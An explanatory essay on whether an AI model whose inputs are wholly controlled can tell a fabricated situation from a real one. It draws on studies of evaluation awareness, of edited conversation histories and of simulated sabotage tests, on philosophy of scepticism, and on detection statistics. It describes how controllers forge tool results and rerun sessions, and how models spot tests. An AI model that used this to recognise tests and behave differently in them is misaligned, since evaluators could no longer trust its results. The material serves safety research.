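# Can an AI whose every input is controlled detect a fabricated world?

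## What total input control means for a model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. Chatbots and software agents such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT run on such models. Many models also accept images, and they can use "tools" to search the web, run programs or send messages. A model at work has no other contact with the world, so whoever assembles its text and images controls all the information it receives and could in principle show it an invented world. Philosophers have discussed minds in this position since Descartes imagined an evil demon who controls everything a person perceives, and language models are ordinarily in it because of how the software works.

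People who worry about the misuse of AI would like a model to recognise an invented world, for example when somebody has disguised a crime as a lawful order. Researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour would like it not to, because they routinely build invented situations for their tests.

### What reaches a model, and through whose hands

A model's *context* is the text and other data it processes as it works. The context usually starts with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator (the business or person who has built a product on the model). Users' messages and the model's earlier replies follow, along with any documents and images the users attach. If the model uses tools, the context also includes their results.

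Tools such as web search do not let a model check the world independently. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, explains that the model "never runs anything on its own". It writes a structured request, for instance the name of a search tool and a query. In the most common arrangement, the operator's software carries out the request and puts the result into the conversation. The model receives only that result and the operator's description of the tool, with no view of the software itself. A tool with the description "searches today's newspapers" could be reading from a folder of forgeries, and nothing in the exchange would look different.

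Anthropic's own servers run a few tools, including web search. An operator who wanted to forge the news would have to leave out web search and supply a substitute, but Anthropic would not, because it controls the servers.

OpenAI describes the same limit in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), its account of the public document on how it wants its models to behave. It points out that a model has nothing to go on except the conversation in front of it, and seldom has a complete picture of the user's circumstances or aims. In October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised the Spec around five values, but rewording the document could not remove this limit.

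The *controller* of a model is whoever decides everything it sees, who may be its developer, its operator, or a thief running a copy. *Total input control* means the model receives only what the controller supplies or lets through. A *fabricated world* is a set of inputs that looks like the real world but is false in ways that matter to the model's decision. Only part of it needs to be false. For example, a controller can pass along a thousand genuine web pages and alter one.

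### The forged ruling

Suppose an official in a president's office asks a model to draft arrest orders for opposition legislators. The model refuses because the request looks like part of an illegal seizure of power. The official's staff then open a new session and add a forged ruling from the country's constitutional court to the context. The ruling finds that the legislators conspired to falsify an election and empowers the president to detain them. When the model searches for news, the staff supply fake reports of the ruling from four newspapers. When it queries the court's registry, a staff member, or perhaps another language model, replies as a clerk and confirms the case number.

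Everything the model can inspect now agrees that the orders are lawful. But suppose instead that the court really did issue this ruling, that the newspapers reported it, and that the clerk is a clerk. The model's context could be the same to the last letter. (What the model ought to do in either case is a further question, since it might have grounds to refuse a real court as well.)

### Four powers of a controller

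The staff had the power to choose the model's inputs, and the question of whether a model can detect a fabricated world is about that power. They also made the model forget their first attempt, which is a different power. A controller may have two more.

Resetting a conversation takes almost no effort. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the API keeps no memory between requests by default, so the caller sends the entire conversation each time. A caller who dislikes an answer can cut the conversation back to an earlier point, change something and resend it. The model has no record of the failed attempts. If it spots a wrong case number on the first run, the staff can correct the number and run the conversation again, and the model won't remember having been suspicious.

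A caller who resends the history can also rewrite it, including the model's own messages. Anthropic says that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude". The staff could insert a turn in which the model examined the ruling and concluded that it was genuine, then have the model continue from there.

Anthropic narrowed this power for its customers in 2026. Under the policy in *Preserved thinking*, the interface checks that each record of the model's reasoning comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. The check applies to every account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2. Its stated purpose is to stop outsiders from extracting the reasoning to train their own models. It only partly protects the model against deception, because a customer can ask the interface to drop the reasoning and accept the edited conversation. The check runs on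 Anthropic's side, so it does not restrain Anthropic or a thief with a copy of the model.

Models sometimes notice such edits. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected trivial questions, such as whether a model preferred indie games or blockbusters, that the model answered the same way through seven rewordings. They inserted text arguing for the other answer into the model's own turns, then asked the model whether anyone had inserted any of its earlier words. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, noticed between 9% and 35% of these edits, depending on where the text appeared, and never flagged an unedited conversation. With the strongest prompting the researchers tried, it noticed 95% of the edits to its reasoning.

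The model's ability to identify an edit was separate from its ability to resist one. In a quarter of the cases with planted reasoning, the model returned to its own preference while still claiming the planted words as its own. It detected edits mainly by their mismatched style, so a forger who imitated its style would presumably be harder to detect.

The controller's remaining power is over the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. In *AI pulls back the curtain*, Nadeau lists modifying a model so that it takes its situation to be real as one way to keep tests informative. Researchers have tried this by further training and by "steering", adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs. A controller who can do this reliably has little need for a convincing fabricated world.

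A developer holds all four powers, as does anyone who runs a copy of the weights on private machines, whether the weights were published or stolen. A customer who reaches the model through the developer's interface can choose the inputs, rerun the conversation and, within limits, edit the history, but usually cannot change the weights. Most of the evidence on detection concerns the choice of inputs. Even if a model detected fabricated inputs well, a developer could still deceive it by retraining it.

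### What does not arrive with the inputs

The model's weights still hold what it learned in training, which may include the country's constitution, the names of the judges and the way this court writes its opinions. A forged ruling that relied on a repealed article would conflict with that knowledge. But the forged ruling is dated last week, after the model's training stopped. As Anthropic notes, a model needs a tool to fetch anything outside its training data.

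A model also has its own computation, which it can use to compare dates, redo sums and look for contradictions without the controller's permission. The results are mixed. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) quotes from the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, in a simulated setting where it could have tampered with software that other people install. The model found a real bug in the code of a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep machines out. It also counted 63 characters in a file's fingerprint that had 64, and noted "suspect synthetic". The environment was synthetic, so the suspicion happened to be correct, but it was based on a miscount that would have raised the same suspicion about a genuine file.

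Computation may also help a model tell its own words from other people's. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models that have gone through the later stages of training recognise and react to text they generated themselves. This gives a model some ability to detect edits to its own turns, but it doesn't help with a fabricated court ruling, which isn't presented as the model's own writing.

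The operator decides which tools exist, but the model decides when to call them and how to word its requests, and the controller must have an answer ready. The staff prepared four newspapers, but the model may ask for the judge's earlier opinions or the court's calendar on the day of the hearing. The staff may make a mistake each time they get a request they didn't expect. They can avoid answering by reporting that the service is down. They can also use resets to reduce the model's advantage, because after watching ten sessions they will have a fair idea of what it tends to ask.

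### Two errors, and how to count them

A model given the file about the ruling can make two mistakes. It can believe a forgery and help with a coup, or it can disbelieve a genuine file and obstruct a lawful government or treat real people's affairs as an exercise with no consequences. Here, "believe" need only mean that the model's answers and actions treat the file as genuine. A *false alarm* is a genuine situation that the model judges to be fabricated.

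A common way to score a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The detector may be a separate program or the model itself, asked to rate how suspicious a situation seems. Suppose it gives three forged files scores of 90, 60 and 40, and three genuine files 70, 30 and 20. The forged file with 90 scores higher than all three genuine files, and those with 60 and 40 each score higher than two, so the forged file scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs. The AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. In most of the research, the fakes are tests and the real cases come from *deployment*, the actual use of a model.

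The AUROC does not determine which score should trigger an alarm. If the detector raises an alarm for scores above 50, it catches two of the three forgeries and raises one false alarm. With a threshold of 80, it catches one forgery and raises no false alarms.

The rarity of forgeries matters just as much. Suppose models encounter 1,000 rulings of this kind, 10 of them forged, and a detector flags 90% of the forgeries and 10% of the genuine rulings. It would flag 108 rulings, 99 of them genuine.

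A detector can also seem accurate because it suspects everything. It lets few forgeries through, but it is useless because it rejects genuine records too. When Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 about records of coding work, it disowned nearly all of them, including most of its own successful sessions.

### Why tests are the main evidence

Research on *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test and not in real use, is the nearest thing to direct evidence about fabricated worlds. A test is also a fabricated situation. Its makers know which cases were fake and, unlike coup plotters, publish their methods.

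In a well-known early case from 2024, testers inserted a sentence about the best pizza topping into hundreds of pages of essays by the investor Paul Graham to see whether Claude 3 Opus could find it. The model found it and added that somebody might have put it there as a joke or a test. Nadeau, who retells the episode, writes that such remarks have since become commonplace. But he also knows or suspects that the evaluations he cites would have looked fake to a human reader, so the models' success is weaker evidence of how they would handle a careful forgery.

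Many people who build artificial situations have no reason to be careful. Training, like testing, can place a model in invented situations. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) describes a training system in which a small model generates the tasks, users, tool results and rewards. The simulation was good enough for training, although a stronger model acting as judge rated the quality of the tool results only 3.77 out of 5, compared with 4.64 for the users.

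In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put more effort into their simulation. They tested whether models would sabotage safety research if they worked inside an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the world by writing the user's messages and inventing the result of every tool call. If the model under test refused or voiced suspicion, Sonnet could roll the conversation back and try another approach, much as the official's staff did. The team had also intercepted the traffic of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and copied its tools and the pattern of its requests.

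They then showed models fabricated sessions of ordinary coding work alongside real ones from the institute's own staff and asked which was the evaluation. Most did worse than chance, and the best scored 62%. But every model tested on the sabotage scenarios could still tell them from real use. Souly and colleagues separate clues in the environment, such as an implausible tool result, from clues in the task itself. They had removed most of the environmental clues, but the models often pointed out that the sabotage scenarios were unusually sensitive and high-stakes.

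Few test makers go this far, and a determined deceiver could go further. A coup plotter needs only one session to succeed, can spend months preparing it, and may hold the weights. A model's success at detecting ordinary tests is therefore weak evidence that it would detect the plotter's deception. Its failures are stronger evidence that it could be fooled, because someone with less at stake has already fooled it. However, someone who stole the model might lack the logs of real use that the institute had to copy from.

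The coup file contains the same kind of clue that gave the sabotage scenarios away. Requests to arrest legislators are rare and grave, so a model might reasonably think a test is likelier than a coup. But a real constitutional crisis would look just as rare and grave, and a model that relied on this clue alone would dismiss the genuine ruling along with the forged one.

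## Philosophical arguments about a wholly deceived mind

René Descartes gave the problem its classic form in his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). He wanted to know which of his beliefs were certain, so he looked for grounds to doubt them. He had often dreamt that he was sitting dressed by the fire when he was undressed in bed, and he found "no certain marks" to tell waking from sleep. (He later proposed that waking experiences differ from dreams in fitting together with the rest of a person's memories.) Finally, he supposed that a powerful and malicious demon was producing everything he perceived, including his own hands.

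The demon supports an argument in five steps:

1. If a demon produced all my experiences, they could be exactly as they are now.
2. So anything I notice in my experience could occur in a real world or in the demon's.
3. Evidence that would be the same in both cases cannot settle which of them I am in.
4. My experience is my only evidence about the world outside my mind.
5. So I cannot settle whether that world is real or the demon's work.

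Descartes needed a demon for step 1, because nobody else could copy everything a person sees and feels. For a language model, the step is plainly true, since a controller can supply any text that a real situation could have produced. Given the same text and the same weights, the probability of each possible answer is the same whether the court ruling is forged or genuine. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) makes a similar point about software in general, including simple programs that trade on financial markets. A perfect simulation is possible for some AI agents, though we don't know whether anyone could build one for a human being.

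Step 4 is less secure because a model also has knowledge from its training, which a controller who can't change the weights did not choose. But the model can't use that knowledge to detect a forgery that matches, word for word, what the court would have written, because it would apply the same knowledge to both files and reach the same conclusion.

Descartes reasoned that two and three make five even in a dream, but then asked how he knew that an all-powerful God did not make him go wrong each time he added them. Someone who controls only a model's inputs can't make it add wrongly in this way, but someone who can retrain it might be able to.

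The argument is about certainty. Descartes granted that his ordinary opinions were "still highly probable" and more reasonable to believe than to deny, and he treated them as false only as an exercise. He thought this was safe because he was seeking knowledge and did not have to act. A model that has received the official's request must eventually decide whether to draft the arrest orders. It can suspend judgment about the ruling and ask for more evidence, but the controller supplies that evidence too.

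### The brain in a vat

Later philosophers replaced the demon with a scientist who keeps a brain in a vat, wired to a computer that simulates a world. The computer sends the brain the signals a body would send, and updates what the brain sees when it tries to walk. A model is in a similar position, since somebody else receives its tool calls and decides what to send back. *Brain in a Vat* (2023), a paper from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, describes current language models as nothing more than brains in a vat, because their makers build them from statistical patterns in text.

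The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* presents the sceptic's argument as two premises and a conclusion. If I know some fact about the world, then I know that I am not a brain in a vat. I do not know that I am not a brain in a vat. Therefore, I do not know the fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* explains that the sceptic defends the second premise by pointing out that a brain in a vat would have the same experience one actually has.

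By this standard, the model does not know that the court's ruling is genuine, because it can't rule out that the staff forged the whole file. But it wouldn't know this about any other ruling either, and neither would a human lawyer who had sat in the courtroom. Because nobody ever meets this standard, it doesn't help in deciding which files to trust.

### Putnam on what a brain in a vat can think

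In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam tried to show that the vat hypothesis must be false. His argument depends on what makes a word stand for a thing. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt one of his examples. Ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a student, reads the same sentence in a very short article and sends it to a friend. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this, but the ants have said nothing about him. Although Luke knows nothing else about Peano, his word stands for Peano because he picked it up from people whose use of the name goes back to the man himself.

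If a brain has spent its whole life in a vat, its word "vat" has no history connecting it to the vat that holds the brain. If the word stands for anything, it stands for the simulated vats the brain has seen. So when the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it is thinking that it is in a simulated vat, which is false. The thought is also false for anyone who is not in a vat. Because it is false in both cases, Putnam concluded that we can know we are not brains in vats.

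Chalmers (2003) offers a way around this in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*. He concedes that "brain" and "vat" may get their meaning from the particular things a thinker has met. But he argues that more general terms do not, so even a lifelong brain in a vat could correctly think "my inputs come from a computer simulation of a world, and my outputs go back to it".

Putnam's argument fails for a brain that was put in a vat last week. That brain learned the word "vat" from real vats, so if it thinks it is in a vat, it is right. Chalmers imagines that somebody in Tucson connected him to a simulation yesterday. In the simulation, he flew to Las Vegas and is now gambling in a casino. He is wrong to believe that he is in Las Vegas, because by "Las Vegas" he still means the city he has known about for most of his life. He still correctly believes that he was born in Sydney.

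A language model that learned from human writing seems closer to the recent case. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that its words may well refer to real things, because the text it learned from has a history that leads back to those things. They imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber where a text screen is his only contact with the outside, and learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably accept that Izzy is talking about the real world. If a model is like Izzy, its word "court" already meant real courts before the official's staff showed it a forged ruling. Its suspicion "somebody forged this" would then be about a real forgery and could be true.

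Other writers doubt that models' words refer so easily. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) cites the philosopher Saul Kripke's view that a speaker who borrows a word must intend to refer to the same thing others do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have such an intention, but they warn against asking more of models than of children, who refer to things without thinking about it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects instead that a history of past uses does not explain how a borrowed meaning guides what the model does.

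This dispute has limited bearing on detection. Whichever theory of the model's words is right, the police officers who receive the arrest orders will take the names on them to mean real people, and the model may or may not respond differently to forged and genuine files. A clear case of lifelong deception would require training a model entirely on invented text about an invented world. Some training already uses simulated users and tools, but the models that simulate them learned from human writing.

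### Chalmers on worlds made of bits

Chalmers accepts that he can't rule out being in a simulation, but he denies that most of his beliefs would then be false. He starts from three hypotheses: that computation underlies physics, that beings outside our space and time created the universe, and that our minds are outside physical space but interact with it. Any of them might be true, and none would mean that there are no tables. If physicists found that particles consist of bits, people would conclude that tables consist of bits too. Chalmers then argues that someone who has always lived in a complete simulation is in the world that the three hypotheses together describe. If so, that person's table exists, and their belief that there is a table in the room is true.

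The answer depends on the simulation being complete and lifelong. Chalmers works through several variants, with different results:

| Situation | Beliefs that are mostly true | Beliefs that are mostly false |
|---|---|---|
| Always in a complete simulation | Everyday beliefs | A few about the ultimate nature of things |
| Created recently, with ready-made memories, in a new simulation | About the present | About the past |
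| Moved recently from the real world into a simulation | About the past | About present surroundings |
| In a simulation of one small area | About things nearby | About things far away |

The model given the forged ruling was, in effect, in the real world during training and has only now moved to a simulation. It correctly believes that its country has a constitutional court but falsely believes that the court ruled against the legislators.

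The staff's forgery also resembles what Chalmers calls a "just-in-time" simulation, whose makers build only what the subject is about to encounter. Such a simulation takes little work to start, but its makers must keep a record of everything they have made up and invent more whenever the subject goes somewhere new. He compares it to the film *The Truman Show*, in which a man lives among actors and props without knowing it. Truman is right about the table in front of him but badly wrong about matters further from home. Chalmers thinks it would be worse to discover that one was in Truman's position than that one had always lived in a complete simulation.

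His defence of simulated objects does not support the claim that the court's decision is real in the world the model has been given. The defence requires something in the computer that plays the object's role, down to the particles in the strictest version. The staff only wrote a document describing a hearing that never took place, even in simulation.

### Schneider on worlds built to deceive

In *Illusory world skepticism* (2024), Susan Schneider says that even a complete simulation can be a deception. She imagines a superintelligent AI called Pandora that builds a simulated world to mislead the people inside it. Pandora invents its laws of nature, its history and a religion, then fills it with AIs that spread disinformation. Schneider grants that the objects in this world are real and consist of bits, but she thinks the inhabitants are still living in an illusion because Pandora set out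 to distort their beliefs. Physicists who simulate particle collisions also build artificial worlds, but they aim for accuracy.

Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that Pandora may intend to deceive people but fail. If people's beliefs about nature concern their own world, then those who discover the laws she invented are right, because those are the laws of that world. Chalmers has no clear picture of how simulators could deceive people about everything, but he can see how they could deceive people about many particular facts, using the same kinds of misinformation that already exist.

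The official's staff need only misinformation of that kind. They don't care what the model believes about physics, and they would rather leave most of its beliefs true, because a familiar background makes the ruling more credible.

Schneider also argues that we should take seriously the possibility that we are in a deceptive simulation ourselves. That argument rests on speculation about alien civilisations and the AIs they might build, and she allows that the chance may be below ten per cent. Her main point, that a world can be real while somebody systematically misleads the people in it, doesn't depend on this speculation, since human beings already forge documents.

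### Bostrom on editing and rerunning

A simulation with errors could still deceive its inhabitants if the simulators can undo the discovery of those errors. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) thinks simulators could leave out anything the inhabitants would not notice, such as the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, and add detail when somebody looked through a microscope. If people noticed an error, the simulators could edit their brains, or return to a point a few seconds earlier and run things differently so that the error never came up.

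Nobody can return a human brain to an earlier state, but people routinely do this with software. A program's state is a set of stored numbers, which anybody with access can copy and load later. A player who loses a game reloads an earlier save, and an engineer restores a broken server from a backup. A language model is even easier to reset, because the official's staff need only shorten or rewrite the conversation's text.

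Bostrom assumes that the director of a simulation has enough computing power to track the detailed beliefs of every brain in it. The official's staff can read only what the model writes, so if the model refuses without explaining why, they may not know which part of the file to fix.

The staff's ability to discard and rerun sessions undermines a natural reply to the sceptic, "If this were fake, I would have noticed something by now." The model may have noticed in a session that the staff discarded, and they will keep one in which it noticed nothing. A smooth conversation is therefore weaker evidence of a genuine situation than it seems to the model. It is still some evidence, because a clumsy forger might never produce a smooth session, even after many attempts.

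An observer can also mistake their own error for a flaw in the world. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, is very sceptical of anyone who reports a glitch. Hallucination, misremembering and fraud would produce such reports whether or not we were in a simulation, and he thinks capable simulators would hide their real mistakes anyway. GPT-6 Astra miscounted the characters in a file's fingerprint and took its own error as a sign of a fake.

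### Certainty, probability and a controller with limits

No further document could prove to the model that the ruling is genuine, because the staff could forge a second registry entry or a sworn statement from the judge. Chalmers makes the general point in *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?* (2022), an excerpt from his book *Reality+* in the magazine Nautilus. He argues that simulators could simulate any evidence that one is not in a simulation.

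Evidence of a simulation can be very strong. The simulators could lift the Sydney Harbour Bridge into the air and turn it upside down. But Chalmers points out that even this would not be proof, since all-powerful wizards in a real world might be trying to convince its inhabitants that they are in a simulation. The official's staff could try something similar with much less effort, by telling the model that a real request is a training exercise and that nobody will be arrested. A model that checked only for forgeries presented as real would have no defence against this.

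Even without proof, the model can estimate the probability that a ruling is forged. Suppose it knows that 10 in every 1,000 rulings are forgeries, as before, and has no information that distinguishes this ruling from the others. Bostrom proposes a "bland indifference principle" under which the model should put the chance of forgery at 1%. He compares this to carrying a gene that has no visible effects. If you know what percentage of the population carries the gene and you haven't been tested, that percentage is the chance that you carry it.

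The principle requires a known proportion, and there are no published figures on how many plotters forge court rulings. It still helps guard against false alarms. Bostrom remarks that if brains in vats were rare enough compared with brains in skulls, we would have no grounds for seriously doubting that our own brains are in skulls. Similarly, the mere possibility of forgery is no reason to reject a genuine court ruling.

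How much a model can improve on such a starting estimate depends on who is deceiving it. Step 1 of the demon argument requires only that a perfect forgery be possible, and a demon can always produce one. The official's staff have to finish their forgery before the legislators meet, with the people and money available, and without knowing everything the model learned in training. The model may have read hundreds of the court's opinions, while the staff have read three. Bostrom's simulators are not all-powerful either, but he imagines them as a superintelligent civilisation with ages to perfect its technique.

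A dispute about small simulations gives some idea of how costs grow. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggested that simulators might build a single city and fake the news from everywhere else. Chalmers objected that a resident who remembers a long video call with somebody in California must have talked to something, and that a crude imitation would be easy to detect. A good imitation would talk about its own friends, who might appear on video in turn, and before long the simulators would be building billions of people. (Daniel Dennett had earlier argued that a brain free to explore would overwhelm its simulators.)

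A language model is much easier to deceive than Chalmers's city-dweller. In a new session it usually doesn't remember earlier calls, so the controller doesn't have to stay consistent with them. Most of its input is text, and another language model can play a part such as the court's clerk. Schwitzgebel helped make a language model that imitated Dennett, and some people could not tell its text from his, although Chalmers notes that they saw only short samples.

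The controller can also save effort by forging less. Staff who pass along the genuine news and alter only the reports of one ruling have very little to write. But what they write has to agree with a great deal of real material that they may not have read, and they may get something wrong. The demon argument leaves open how likely they are to make a mistake and how likely the model is to notice it.

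## How much evidence separates a forgery from the real thing

A reader can tell the staff's forgeries from the court's own rulings only to the extent that the two sources produce the same texts at different rates. Statistics sets exact limits on how well anyone can do this, whether a language model or a human expert.

### The best that any detector can do

Suppose a model can examine only the way a ruling refers to earlier cases, and the frequencies (invented for this example) are as follows.

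| How the ruling refers to earlier cases | Genuine rulings | Forgeries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| By number | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
| Not at all | 20% | 25% | 5 points |

The *total variation distance* (TV) between the two sources is half the sum of the differences. The differences add up to 20 percentage points, so TV is 0.1. The general formula is:

TV = ½ × Σ |F(x) − G(x)|

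Here x is a possible observation, such as "refers to cases by number". F(x) is the probability of observing it in a forgery, and G(x) is the probability in a genuine ruling. The bars make every difference positive, and Σ adds the differences over all possible observations. TV is 0 if the two sources produce every observation equally often, and 1 if no observation could come from both.

If forgeries and genuine rulings are equally common, the best strategy is to guess whichever source produces the observation more often. The model would accept rulings that refer to cases by name and reject the rest. It would correctly classify 50% of the genuine rulings and 60% of the forgeries, or 55% overall.

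*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) derives the general rule for a similar problem, telling AI-written essays from human ones. The best detector picks the source more likely to have produced the observation x, so it is wrong whenever x came from the other source. If F(x) and G(x) are the probabilities that each source produces x, the smaller of the two, summed over all x, is 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the sources. Each source supplies half the cases, so the detector's error rate is (1 − TV)/2 and it is right with probability ½ + TV/2. No program can beat this limit without more to observe.

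TV limits other measures of detection too. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) explains that a detector's hit rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) shows that the AUROC can't exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is 0.595 when TV is 0.1. The same formula gives the minimum TV for a measured AUROC, which is about 0.55 for an AUROC of 0.9.

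*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives an equivalent definition of TV. If forgeries are paired with genuine rulings so that as many pairs as possible are identical, TV is the share of pairs that still differ. At a TV of 0.1, nine pairs in ten are identical. A controller who alters only a few items in otherwise genuine data leaves fewer places where the forgery can differ from the real thing.

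A low TV can still allow certainty in rare cases. Suppose 1% of genuine rulings contain a detail that no forger could produce, and the two sources are otherwise alike. TV is then 0.01, and the best detector is right only 50.5% of the time. But when that detail appears, the detector can be sure the ruling is genuine.

In practice nobody knows F and G. Schnell points out that human writing has no single distribution, because a schoolchild in an exam writes differently from a novelist on a fifteenth draft. Forgers differ too, and a hurried aide would make different mistakes from an intelligence service.

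Schnell describes two experiments that show how much it matters to compare a text with genuine writing of the same kind. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% as machine-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%. The detectors were responding to predictable wording, which is common both in machine text and in careful writing by people using a second language. Another team built detectors for a single graduate entrance exam and separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly, with no sign of bias against non-native writers. A court's formulaic prose could cause false alarms in the same way, unless the model can compare it with that court's usual rulings.

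### How weak clues add up

Most details in a ruling prove little by themselves, but a long file contains many. An examiner can combine them by starting with the odds of forgery before anyone looks at the file. If 1 ruling in 1,000 is a forgery, those odds are 1 to 999. For each observation, the examiner then multiplies the odds by its probability in a forgery divided by its probability in a genuine ruling.

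A hundred independent observations that each favour forgery by 1.05 to 1 multiply the odds by 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131. Starting odds of 1 to 999 become 131 to 999, which is a probability of about 12%. Reaching even odds would take 142 such observations, and reaching 99% would take 236.

Turing calls this the "factor principle" in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a Second World War paper that stayed secret for decades. Codebreaking could involve thousands of factors, so Turing added their logarithms instead of multiplying them, in units called decibans. The hundred observations provide about 21 decibans of evidence, less than the 30 needed to raise a starting chance of 1 in 1,000 to about even.

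The figure of 131 applies only if all hundred observations point towards forgery. In a typical forgery, many would point the other way. Suppose each of a hundred details has a 52.5% chance of appearing in a forgery and a 50% chance in a genuine ruling. A detail's presence favours forgery by 1.05 to 1, and its absence favours a genuine ruling by about as much. A typical forgery would contain 52 or 53 of the details, so the combined factor would be only about 1.13. Reaching 131 would typically take about 3,900 details.

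This follows a general rule, cited in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, that reliable detection takes on the order of 1/TV² independent samples. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows why that many is enough. If TV is 0.1, some set of results is 10 percentage points more common in forgeries. The detector counts how many of its observations fall in that set and reports a forgery if the count is above the midpoint between the counts expected from real and forged sources. The chance of either kind of error is at most e^(−n × TV²/2), where n is the number of observations and e is about 2.718. With 1,000 observations, that is under 1%, whereas a single observation would identify the source correctly only 55% of the time.

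Evidence can also build up only so fast. A proof about detecting tampered AI systems in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) includes the step that the total variation distance (TV) for n independent samples is at most n times the TV for one. If each observation has a TV of 0.001, a hundred of them have a TV of at most 0.1, and the best detector is still right at most 55% of the time.

A model with tools can also choose what to look at next. Schnell contrasts the reader of a finished essay with the questioner in Turing's imitation game, who can pursue a surprising answer. Each way of questioning has its own TV, and a good questioner picks the one with the highest. The freedom to adapt can't lower the best achievable accuracy and may raise it a lot. But this comparison assumes that the respondents' way of answering stays fixed. The official's staff can also adapt their answers and restart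 the conversation.

### When clues share a cause

Multiplying the factors is correct only if the clues are independent both among forgeries and among genuine rulings. Turing illustrates this with a man who may have died of heart failure. The man died in bed, slept on the ground floor, and had a father who died of heart failure. With Turing's made-up statistics, these facts multiply odds of 1 to 4 by 64, giving 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure. This calculation is right only if men who sleep on the ground floor are no more likely than other men to die in bed. But frailty might make a man more likely to do both, and multiplying the factors would then count his frailty twice.

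Suppose the constitutional court has a new clerk whose phrasing is slightly unusual, and a model finds a hundred odd sentences in a genuine ruling. If it treats them as independent, it puts the chance of forgery at 12%. But if such sentences always occur together, in forgeries and genuine rulings alike, the other 99 add no evidence beyond the first, so the correct factor for all hundred is 1.05 and the chance of forgery stays at about 0.1%. If the sentences fall into ten independent groups, the factor is 1.05¹⁰, or 1.63, and the chance is still below 0.2%.

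Ignoring a connection between clues can also make a model too likely to accept a forgery. For example, two dates may each look normal on their own even though they can't both be right.

Turing also warned that the method compares only the theories that somebody has thought of. He imagined three messages that each had V and G as their 17th and 18th letters. He guessed that the chance that the cipher always put those letters there was only 1 in 5 million, but the coincidence raised the odds to about 60 to 1 in favour. He then called his argument partly fallacious, because the letters might, for example, be fixed for that day only. Similarly, a model might reject a ruling as a forgery because it doesn't resemble the court's earlier ones, without considering that the court has hired somebody new.

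### Why most alarms can be false

The detector described earlier flags 90% of forgeries and 10% of genuine rulings. If only 1 ruling in 1,000 is a forgery, then among 10,000 rulings it flags 9 of the 10 forgeries and 999 of the 9,990 genuine ones, so under 1% of the rulings it flags are forgeries.

An alarm multiplies the odds of forgery by nine, but that raises them only from 1:999 to 1:111. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than one genuine ruling in a thousand while still catching 90% of the forgeries.

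The same detector would be right in 90% of its alarms if half of all rulings were forgeries. An accuracy figure from an experiment with equal numbers of real and artificial cases therefore doesn't carry over to ordinary use, where artificial cases may be much rarer.

The result also depends on which cases the model compares this one with. Forgeries may be very rare among all court rulings but much more common among rulings that accompany a request to arrest the opposition. If 1 in 10 of those were forged, the same alarm would be right half the time. Without statistics for such a narrow group, two careful reasoners could reach very different conclusions from the same clues.

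### Differences that no feasible test can find

TV measures how well a detector with unlimited computing power could do, but a real detector has limited time to compute. Cryptographers call two sources *computationally indistinguishable* if no efficient program can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing, even if the TV between them is large.

The exact definition uses a number n for the size of the problem, such as the length of a secret key. Let D be any program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and which outputs 1 to mean "forged". For two sources Fₙ and Gₙ, consider the difference:

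|Pr[D(Fₙ) = 1] − Pr[D(Gₙ) = 1]|

This is the program's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate. The sources are computationally indistinguishable if, for every such program, the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other fixed power of 1/n as n grows.

A *pseudorandom generator* is the standard example. It might stretch 128 random bits into a million bits that look random. It has only 2¹²⁸ possible outputs, a tiny fraction of all million-bit strings, so the TV between its output and true randomness is almost 1. A detector with unlimited time could try every starting value and see whether any produces the string. At a billion billion attempts per second, this would take about ten trillion years. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that good generators leave no practical shortcut.

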